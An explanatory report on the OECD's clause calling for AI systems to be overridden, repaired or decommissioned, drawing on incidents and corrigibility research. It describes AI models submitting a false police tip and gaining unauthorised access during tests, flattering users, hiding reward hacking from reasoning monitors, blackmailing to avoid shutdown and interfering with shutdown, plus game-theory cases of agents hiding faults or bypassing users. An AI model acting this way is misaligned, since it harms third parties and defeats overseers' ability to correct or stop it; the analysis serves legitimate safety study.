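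A chatbot that flatters its users raises the opposite difficulty. Suppose people enjoy its praise, but its developer decides that it agrees with them too readily. If users' wishes determined which behaviour was undesired, the flattery would not count, and the clause would apply only if the flattery risked causing undue harm. It might, since Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and constant agreement could encourage someone in a dangerous belief. For most users, however, the harm might be slight or hard to prove.

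It makes more sense to treat the developer's judgement as sufficient, because the clause is about being able to correct a system, and a developer should not have to prove harm before changing its own product. Users may dislike the change, but the clause gives them no right to keep the earlier version. The clause also doesn't help much if the developer likes the flattery because it is good for business. An outside critic could call the behaviour undesired, but the developer could reply that no correction is needed.

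### The false police tip of July 2026

In both examples, somebody knows what the system is doing, but nobody did on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

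The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The message asked the police to get in touch, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), but *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that it included no name or contact details.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached homicide investigators. They did not explain why it had gone to spam. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

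This was undesired behaviour by almost any standard. The police objected to it, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes it among the sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. But Claude had not clearly disobeyed its instructions. ABC News reports that Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms. If "undesired" meant only "against instructions", the clause might not cover the case. The broader wording helps here because people cannot list in advance everything they do not want a system to do.

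Whether the model risked causing undue harm is more debatable. Anthropic described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the spam label kept the tip away from detectives. But a false lead could have wasted investigators' time, distressed the victim's family or directed suspicion at an innocent person. On that view, the event was a near miss and therefore an AI hazard under the OECD's definition.

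The delay occurred because nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for ten weeks, not because of confusion over who was responsible. Anthropic had developed the model and was also running it, so it did not have to wait for another company to act. Once it knew, it was able to intervene. Stan reports that it turned off live internet access for its internal tests, and Fortune reports that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

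Incidents are also difficult to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done. In August 2026 it came across transcripts that this search had missed, which led it to the fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

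In these four cases, the people running the tests also wrongly believed that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, and had told it so. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A person who believes that a system cannot reach the outside world has little reason to interrupt it.

The override clause arguably implies a requirement to detect undesired behaviour, because the mechanisms should "ensure" that people can respond to it, and they cannot respond to what they do not know about. But a company could also claim to meet the clause with a reliable off switch and no monitoring.

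Other provisions make that position harder to defend. Under Principle 1.5, AI actors should keep systems traceable and manage risks continually. The OECD's description of the AI system lifecycle also includes a phase called "operate and monitor". None of these provisions sets a time limit for noticing a problem or requires a company to tell the people affected.

After Anthropic briefed the White House, US officials said, according to Stan, that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Unlike the override clause, this statement specifies who must act and what they must do. But a company cannot notify victims of an incident it has not found, so this duty alone would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the tip.

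## What overriding, repairing and safely decommissioning involve

The three remedies in the override clause range from a brief interruption to permanent withdrawal. A serious fault may call for overriding the system, then repairing it, then decommissioning it. Each remedy requires preparations before anything goes wrong. The OECD does not describe these preparations, but engineers have terms for many of them.

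### The vocabulary of control

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200) is a useful source of terms. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this technical specification in April 2024, weeks before the OECD revised its Principles. They took their definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 standard on AI terminology. The definition also depends on an outside agent's ability to intervene. They call this agent the controller, and it can be an authorised person or, for example, a separate safety program.

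ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, through internal parameters or observable behaviour. It must also accept and carry out instructions that change its state. A trading program that shows what it is trading but has no stop function fails the second condition.

Several of the other terms are easier to follow with an example, here a self-driving taxi.

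| Term | Meaning | In the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where someone can apply control | The brake pedal, or the receiver for a remote stop signal |
| Transfer of control | A change in who controls the system | A remote operator takes over from the software |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | Parked at the roadside |
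| Out of control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions | Moving with a broken data link |
| Cost of control | The resources that an intervention uses, and its outside effects | Lost time, stranded passengers, a blocked lane |

Transferring control of a system does not by itself make it safe. If a remote operator has taken over a taxi but not yet braked, the car is still heading for an obstacle. ISO/IEC also class uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator who cannot tell what a system is doing should treat it as unsafe.

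An out-of-control state is much narrower than the loss of control that worried governments at the UK summit. A taxi that loses its signal for two seconds in a tunnel is briefly out of control in the ISO/IEC sense, even if it drives perfectly. ISO/IEC lists ordinary causes such as interrupted communication, defects and a shortage of resources.

The ISO/IEC specification defines 31 terms, but "override", "repair" and "decommission", the three verbs in the OECD's clause, are not among them. Its closest equivalent to overriding a system is a transfer of control followed by a move to a safe state.

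### Overriding a fast agent

An override has four steps: detecting the problem, deciding whether to intervene, intervening, and bringing the system to a safe state. A fast system keeps running throughout, so the damage depends on how long all four steps take, not just on how quickly the stop button works.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to move appointments from an old booking system to a new one. The agent cancels each old booking, creates a new one and sends the patient a text message. Each of these three actions takes one second, so the agent moves 20 appointments a minute. Then it starts reading 04/03 as 3 April when the hospital means 4 March. An automatic check compares the two systems once a minute, and a supervisor can pause the agent from a web page. In the worst case, the error begins just after a check.

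| Step | What happens | Time | Appointments moved to a wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The next automatic check finds the mismatch | 60 seconds | 20 |
| Decide | The supervisor reads the alert and looks at some bookings | 120 seconds | 40 |
| Intervene | The supervisor opens the control page and presses pause | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Reach a safe state | The agent finishes the appointment it is working on | Up to 3 seconds | 1 |
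| Total | | 213 seconds | 71 |

The supervisor has reacted quickly by human standards, but 71 patients have the wrong date. A better button that cut the intervention from 30 seconds to 10 would spare only about seven of them. If the automatic check paused the agent as soon as it found a mismatch, and the supervisor then decided whether to resume, the total would fall to 21. A false alarm would delay the work by a few minutes, which matters little when moving appointments but could cause serious harm in a system that controls ventilators.

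The hospital could also make the agent stop after every 10 appointments until someone has checked them. Then no more than 10 patients would get a wrong date, however slow the supervisor was. But if each check took a minute, the agent would work at a third of its former speed. In ISO terms, that lost time is part of the cost of control. It is also why organisations are tempted to remove such limits once an agent seems reliable.

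### The harm of stopping halfway

A badly timed pause can do harm. If the agent stops just after cancelling an old booking, the patient has no appointment and does not know it. One agent can do this to only one patient at a time, but if the hospital ran 50 copies in parallel and stopped them all at once, about 17 patients would be affected, because each copy spends a third of its time between cancelling an old booking and making a new one.

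Software engineers have a standard way of avoiding this, and ISO/IEC standards include the two main terms. An atomic operation happens completely or not at all. A transaction is a set of related operations that has this property, among others. If the designers treat the two booking changes as one transaction, the agent will respond to a pause by completing both or undoing both. The agent should send the text message last, since nobody can unsend it. Finishing the current appointment may put one more patient on the wrong date, but that is better than leaving the patient with no appointment.

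The hospital as a whole is still not in a safe state. Some appointments are in the old system and others are in the new one, so the staff need to know which to trust. Someone also has to correct the 71 wrong dates and text those patients again. Some systems can never be halted safely, such as an aircraft in flight, which needs a pilot or a simpler controller that can take over.

The supervisor also has to confirm that the pause worked. The web page might show the agent as paused while a background process keeps processing a queue of bookings. It is better to check something the agent does not report itself, such as whether the booking system is still receiving changes after three seconds.

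The hospital should rehearse pausing the agent before putting it to use. Staff could press pause during each of the three actions, try it from the accounts that the night shift uses, and cut the network connection to see what happens. If the agent cannot receive a stop instruction without the network, it should be built to stop when it loses contact. ISO/IEC's specification covers functional and non-functional testing of controllability. In ordinary software practice, functional tests show whether a control works, and non-functional tests show qualities such as its speed and reliability. NIST's provision on deactivation adds that someone should be responsible for using the control. These measures assume that the agent does not work against the pause, which is a separate problem.

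### Repairing a model

Pausing a system leaves the fault in place. A programmer might fix the hospital's date error with one line of code, but faults in a large language model are usually harder to locate. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and developers cannot simply look up which ones cause a particular fault.

Developers often start repairing an AI system with a rollback, which replaces the faulty version with an earlier one. This is quick if they have kept the earlier version and the surrounding software still works with it, but it also brings back that version's faults. Retraining adjusts the model's weights and may remove the cause of the problem, but it takes longer and can create new problems. Filters block or change some inputs or outputs without altering the model. They are quick to add, but they miss whatever their designers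 did not foresee. Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This is also quick and leaves the weights unchanged.

In April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt and a rollback after an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was praising people excessively, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new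 faults.

As in the hospital example, noticing the problem took longer than the first intervention. OpenAI believes that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It had also missed several chances to catch the problem before release. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

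OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update is a good example of a repair under the override clause, though OpenAI did not present it as one. The company judged the behaviour undesired even though trial users had liked it, and it could restore the old version because it had kept a copy and ran the model on its own servers. But the rollback removed only what the update had added. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still described GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style.

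### Repairs that mislead

It can be difficult to tell whether a repair has worked, especially when developers train a model against the same evidence they use to judge the repair. For example, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Penalising a model whenever it writes about such cheating trains it against that evidence, even though the penalty might seem sensible.

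Google examined the effect of such pressure in a small training run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

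These figures imply a large increase in hidden cheating. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the suspicious features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but its direction is worrying because the attempted repair made the fault harder for developers to detect or, in ISO terms, made the model's state less visible to its controller.

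Repairs can also be too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in tests built on fictional dilemmas, where a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation in generated scenarios much like the tests. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more data to about 1 percent.

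The repair succeeded on those tests, but Kutasov and colleagues report that training on similar cases did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. They warn that the method is risky because it hides the evidence of a problem without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The only other production model trained this way was Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, although that does not show that the training contributed to the tip.

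The same research also showed, more encouragingly, that repairs can carry over to new situations. The team trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These conversations looked quite unlike the tests, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Developers should therefore check a repair on cases they did not use to design it, preferably with a measure that the training could not affect.

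### Decommissioning safely

If a repair fails or costs too much, the remaining remedy is to withdraw the system. Under the OECD's definition of the AI system lifecycle, an organisation may decide to retire a system at any point while it is in operation. The Recommendation does not explain what would make decommissioning safe. NIST's provision on phasing out systems without increasing risks offers some guidance but is also general.

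To decommission an AI system safely, an organisation needs, at a minimum, to find out what depends on it, such as an emergency department that uses it to rank patients, and have a substitute ready. Users need warning and time to move their work. The organisation should also cancel the system's passwords and permissions, because an attacker or a forgotten program could still use them. Finally, it should check that no other software is still sending the system requests.

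Data and records require more thought because the Principles support both deleting and keeping them. Privacy, under Principle 1.2, is a reason to delete patients' data when the hospital no longer needs it, but traceability, under Principle 1.5(b), is a reason to keep records, since a patient may ask a year later why they had to wait. A reasonable compromise is to keep the records needed to explain important decisions, restrict access to them, and delete the rest after a set period.

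Safe decommissioning can therefore be slow, but a dangerous system may need to stop at once. The remedies work best together in such cases. An operator can pause the system immediately, switch to a fallback, and then take the time needed to decommission the original system safely.

### The long retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a popular model can be difficult even without an emergency. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. When OpenAI (2026) announced its second attempt to withdraw the model, it explained that some users had needed more time to move their work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model.

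| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT but stays available to other companies' software |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for the original version from May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the remaining access for other software |

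OpenAI gave only 15 days' notice of the second withdrawal and cited low demand. According to The Decoder, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this was still a lot of people. In October 2026, eight months later, some of them were still campaigning to get the model back.

The later steps affect people who may not know that they use GPT-4o, because other companies build OpenAI's models into their products through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that their plugins may rely on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model due to be shut down the same day. Customers who had adapted a model with their own data face a bigger loss. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), the October shutdown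 also covered these customised versions, which would not be restored.

The OECD's clause is about AI systems, and a single model can be part of many systems, as GPT-4o was part of ChatGPT and many other products. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT left it running elsewhere, but shutting it down completely forces other companies to repair or replace their own systems. A developer can therefore decommission a model without knowing everything that will stop working.

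None of this was a response to undue harm, so the case does not show how OpenAI would decommission a dangerous model. It does suggest that users' attachment and hidden dependence would make the decision harder.

### Retired but not gone

Anthropic has said more than most developers about what happens to its models after retirement. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each retired model and to interview the model about its development and use, including its preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

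Anthropic gave several reasons. Retirement takes away models that some users value and that researchers want to compare with newer ones. In tests, some Claude models had also misbehaved when they faced replacement. The most speculative reason, as the company acknowledged, was that the models might have interests that matter morally. But keeping models available costs money, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

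Preserving a model's weights serves the override clause because investigators can study the model after its withdrawal, and the company can restore it if the withdrawal was a mistake. Preservation is compatible with decommissioning, which ends a system's operation and need not destroy it. But a stored model can also be stolen or restarted. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights has no exception for a model withdrawn because it was dangerous, so safety in that case would depend on how securely the weights are stored.

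The word "retired" can also be misleading. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot and to others on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. There was no safety reason to remove it, and many users were glad to keep it. Still, a model that customers can talk to every day has not been decommissioned in the ordinary sense. A government checking whether a harmful system was gone would have to ask who could still run it.

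### Weights that anyone can download

Both OpenAI and Anthropic could make these choices because they controlled the only authorised copies of their models. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A person with the weights and suitable hardware can then copy the model, modify it, and run it without the developer's servers.

After publishing a model for download, the developer can take down the download page, release a corrected version and ask people to stop using the old one. It cannot pause or delete the copies on other people's computers, or make users install the repair. Users can also remove filters that run alongside the model. Changing the licence may deter some companies, but it will not deter criminals.

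Open weights give each operator more control over its own system, but nobody controls all the copies. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can stop it or return to an earlier version at any time, and it never has to accept an update or retirement date chosen by someone else. The developer can't roll back the copies that others run. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator named Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, observed that OpenAI could not have done the same with an open-source model.

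Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to release its weights so that they can keep using the model. On 7 October 2026, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI would not have to pay to run the model, but it could no longer withdraw GPT-4o if someone later discovered a serious danger in it.

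The OECD also favours some openness in the Recommendation that contains the override clause. Under recommendation 2.1(b), governments should consider investing in open-source tools and open datasets. Recommendation 2.2 calls for mechanisms to share "AI knowledge", which the OECD defines to include models, data and code, but only "as appropriate". Neither recommends that developers publish the weights of their most capable models. The Council did not explain how sharing AI knowledge fits with the ability to decommission a system.

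Developers can partly reconcile the two by making the important decisions before they publish a model's weights. They can test the model for dangerous abilities, including with its safeguards removed, and first offer it through their own servers, where they can still withdraw it. If serious problems appear then, they can keep the weights private. Once they have published the weights, only the people running the copies can override, repair or decommission them.

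## Whether the clause requires AI systems to be controllable

The override clause does not mention controllability, but a mechanism that ensures people can override a system gives them some control over it. It is less clear whether the clause requires anything more. It can be read as asking developers to build corrigible systems, meaning systems that do not resist intervention, or as an ordinary product safety measure, comparable to a recall or an emergency stop. The wording best supports a position in between, in which the system should not be able to defeat an override mechanism where one is appropriate, but does not have to be corrigible.

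### The argument from the wording

The case for the more demanding reading has four steps:

1. The clause responds to a worry about people losing control of AI systems.
2. It says that mechanisms should ensure systems "can be" overridden.
3. People cannot reliably override a system that works against them.
4. Developers should therefore design systems that do not do so.

The evidence about the clause's origin is good but not decisive. Paragraph 51 of the OECD's report to its Council links the clause to loss of control, but the later post on the OECD's AI policy website describes the Principles as a response to tangible risks. The motive for a clause also doesn't determine its meaning. A city might require fire escapes because of a hotel fire, and the rule could still cover offices. But the argument doesn't need its first step, because the other steps depend only on the clause's wording and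 on how AI systems behave.

The most important phrase is "can be", because it describes the result that the mechanisms should "ensure". A company whose stop button fails half the time has a mechanism, but it has not ensured that anyone can override the system. This is true whether the button fails because of a broken cable or because an AI agent rewrote its own shutdown script.

It is less clear that resistance always defeats an override. An operator may be able to cancel an agent's passwords or switch off the server it runs on, whatever the agent does. If the agent cannot reach those controls, it is controllable without being corrigible. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its fourth step, namely that developers should remove either a system's tendency to resist or its means of resisting.

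*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term to AI research, argues against relying on barriers alone. A system more intelligent than its developers might get around limits they thought were solid, so the paper prefers a system with no incentive to resist. This objection is serious for an agent that writes and runs its own code on a company's network, but it has little force for a credit-scoring model, which can only produce scores.

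### The product-safety reading

The override clause can be read as a request for familiar safety measures in a new kind of product. A car maker can recall cars with faulty brakes, and a factory worker can stop a press by hitting a red button, without needing a theory of the machine's goals.

Much of the text fits this reading. The OECD defines AI systems as varying in autonomy and sets no minimum, so the clause covers a spam filter as well as the most advanced agent. The clause has no capability threshold for stricter rules and no test of whether a system resists intervention. "Undesired behaviour" also includes plain malfunctions.

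In the slides *The Off Switch*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell distinguishes two kinds of challenge with off switches. The "ordinary" ones are engineering challenges, such as the expense of turning a system off and the difficulty of knowing when to do so. The "extraordinary" challenge is that the system may act to prevent or subvert its own shutdown. On the product-safety reading, the clause is about the ordinary challenges.

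However, even under the product-safety reading, a stop button that the product can disable is unacceptable. A competent inspector would reject a factory press that could lock its own stop button. By the same standard, the developer of an AI agent that can edit files and change permissions would have to deal with the risk that the agent interferes with attempts to stop it. For such systems, the two readings lead to much the same design.

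The two approaches differ more in the evidence a developer should collect. Under a narrow product-safety approach, the developer might press the stop button a thousand times during routine work to confirm that the system always stops. Someone concerned with controllability would also press it when the system is close to finishing a task and has the means to interfere. In tests in 2025 and 2026, many models complied with shutdown, but some interfered with it, sometimes even after being explicitly told to allow it. These results are a good reason to run the second kind of test, although the clause requires neither.

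### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" mainly for reviewing and correcting a system afterwards and for decisions by managers or regulators. For example, a nurse who sets aside a system's bad ranking of emergency patients is exercising control, while a hospital committee that reviews last month's rankings is exercising oversight. The two can overlap, since a person who watches a system live is overseeing it but needs some form of control to step in.

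Manheim and Homewood name the OECD Principles among the texts that refer to human oversight, and warn that such requirements could fix vague or inconsistent ideas in regulation. Their distinction makes the OECD's wording clearer:

| Provision | Control or oversight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Override, 1.4(b) | Control | Someone interrupts the system or sets aside its output during use |
| Repair, 1.4(b) | Mostly oversight | People find a fault and correct it, which may prevent the next failure |
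| Decommission, 1.4(b) | Both | Managers decide to withdraw the system, and operators need the means to stop it |
| Human agency and oversight, 1.2(b) | Both, but the balance is open | A person might be able to step in, or might only review results |

The override clause therefore adds to Principle 1.2(b). A bank could review a sample of its automated loan decisions every month and call this human oversight, even if it had no way to stop the system when it goes wrong. Under the clause, it should also be able to stop the system. The OECD's report to the Council also justified the two provisions differently. It based the reference to human agency and oversight on concerns about misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, and mentioned loss of control only for the override clause.

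The distinction matters for severe risks because, as Manheim and Homewood argue, reviewing failures afterwards is not enough to prevent a loss of control. But control is hard to achieve, because it needs either limits that designers can define in advance or a person who can judge the situation in time. People who monitor machines get tired of alerts, lose their skills and notice failures late. Some approvals are also close to meaningless. A programmer can approve every change an AI agent makes to a large program, but even the program's developers often do not understand what such changes will do.

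Manheim and Homewood propose that developers document each measure, including the risks it addresses, the conditions it depends on and how it can fail. Outsiders could then examine why a company thought a mechanism was sufficient, which would give some meaning to the clause's phrase "as appropriate".

They also point out that research on controlling the most advanced systems is young, and that it is far from clear whether anyone can ever control them robustly. This is a problem for a strict reading of the clause, which naturally implies that nobody should deploy a system if no available mechanism can "ensure" that people can override it. The OECD does not draw that conclusion, and a developer could reply that its mechanism was the best available.

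### What corrigibility would add

Soares and colleagues set a higher standard than controllability. In their definition, a corrigible system does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it creates new systems or modifies itself.

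The override clause clearly covers only part of this. People cannot override a system that blocks its own shutdown or hands its work to a copy that nobody can stop. Manipulation is a harder case. If an agent persuades its operator that nothing is wrong, the operator could still press a working stop button, so the system literally "can be" overridden. The mechanism has failed in practice, but a critic would have to rely on the clause's purpose to say so. The clause also does not call for a system to report a broken stop button, which remains the job of the people who run it.

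Soares and colleagues acknowledge that simple systems are easy to stop with a button. Stopping a system becomes difficult when it can consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or building other systems without a button. The researchers studied an idealised agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score, and asked what score it should receive for shutting down.

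Suppose such an agent earns 100 points for finishing its task and nothing if it is shut down, and there is a 50 percent chance that its operators will press the button. Hiding a fault would reduce that chance to 10 percent, but the extra effort would lower the value of the task to 90 points. The agent can then expect 81 points on average from hiding the fault and 50 from revealing it, so it hides the fault.

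A large reward for shutdown creates the opposite problem. If shutdown earns 200 points, honesty is worth 150. If the agent can alarm its operators, losing the same 10 points, so that they are 90 percent likely to press the button, doing so is worth 189. The agent therefore misbehaves in order to be stopped. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general when the reward is too low or too high.

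In this example, a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, because the agent gets the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Researchers call this utility indifference. *Human Control* (2023) describes a serious weakness in it, which is that an indifferent agent may have no reason to keep the shutdown equipment working or to avoid creating other agents that resist correction. According to the same paper, no algorithm developed by then met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria, except in some toy problems.

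A later paper, *The shutdown problem* (2024), makes the difficulty more precise with three theorems. They suggest that an agent meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, or to get them to press it, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. The theorems concern idealised agents, and today's language models may not meet the conditions. Still, nobody in 2024 had a general method for building corrigible systems, so governments are unlikely to have meant to require corrigibility in a sentence addressed to makers of every kind of AI.

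### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a way to give a system a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

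When the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting. The human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, and either result serves the robot's goal. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The robot treats the off switch as a source of information about what the human prefers.

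For example, an AI purchasing agent might be deciding whether to place a non-refundable order. It estimates that the order is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | No order | 0 |
| Order at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
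| Defer to a user who never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a user who errs with probability *e* | 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* | 9 − 11*e* |

Deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, where *e* is the error rate, and ordering at once is worth 7, so deferring is better only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. With a 10 percent error rate, deferring is worth 7.9. With a 25 percent error rate, it is worth 6.25, so the agent does better by bypassing its user.

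In this example, users who reject good orders account for 9 of the 11 points lost to human error, because good orders are much more common than bad ones. If a user approves everything, deferring is no worse than acting, since both yield 7 points. But the agent's deference then protects nobody, so an incentive to accept overrides is useful only if the person in charge sometimes overrides the agent.

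The incentive to defer also weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If it learns more about its user and the probability of a bad order falls to 0.01, ordering at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Deferring is then better only if the user is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. An agent that is certain the order is good expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − *e*) from deferring, so it gains nothing by deferring and does worse if the user ever makes mistakes.

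Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. They also show that a robot that is too unsure of what people want is safe but not very useful. Unlike the example with a fixed error rate, their model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

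*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs or error. The trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability therefore does not depend on those assumptions.

### When a helpful system still bypasses people

The most damaging objection to the off-switch game is that it relies on the robot having the right goal. The game is based on the theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake. In one example, there is a 10 percent chance that a sign error makes the system treat a large loss as a large gain. The faulty system ignores an instruction to shut down because it calculates that the harmful action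 is excellent. It causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. People can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average whatever instructions they give.

Carey then hard-coded the system to obey the shutdown instruction whatever its goal. People could now achieve an average gain of 0.9. But the losses returned when the faulty system could avoid situations where the button worked.

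This objection is especially relevant to the override clause, which applies when a system shows undesired behaviour or risks causing undue harm. In those cases the design may well be faulty, possibly including the goal, so an incentive that depends on the goal being right is least reliable when people most need it. A small, separately tested component that stops the system regardless of its goal fits the clause better, provided the system can't avoid it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly criticises the game for presupposing an AI that already tries to serve a human's interests, and proposes a way to alter any goal so that the system accepts shutdown.

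Even a system with the right goal may bypass a sensible person if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant with code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

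| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. A user on version 1.0 says no because the average result is negative, and a user on version 2.0 says yes because it is positive. This gives an expected value of 1. The assistant can raise it to 1.75 by asking only when it has version 2.0 code and running version 1.0 code immediately, since the worst result of running that code is only −1.

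The assistant's best policy therefore removes the user's chance to intervene half the time, although both have the same goal and neither makes a mistake. A developer who followed the override clause might insist that the assistant always wait, but this would reduce the user's payoff by 0.75. If the assistant can instead tell the user exactly which code it has, the user can make every decision correctly and the expected value rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also found cases in which partial measures, such as giving the human more information or allowing limited communication, made the AI defer less.

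Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two further doubts. An AI might not value learning about people's preferences. For instance, developers might build it to give special weight to the worst case, and it might then avoid information that could mislead it. It might also misunderstand what people say. In one example, an assistant is 90 percent sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. Booking the room at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first raises this only to 40.5. If the assistant confused "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2 percent of the time, it would do better to book without asking.

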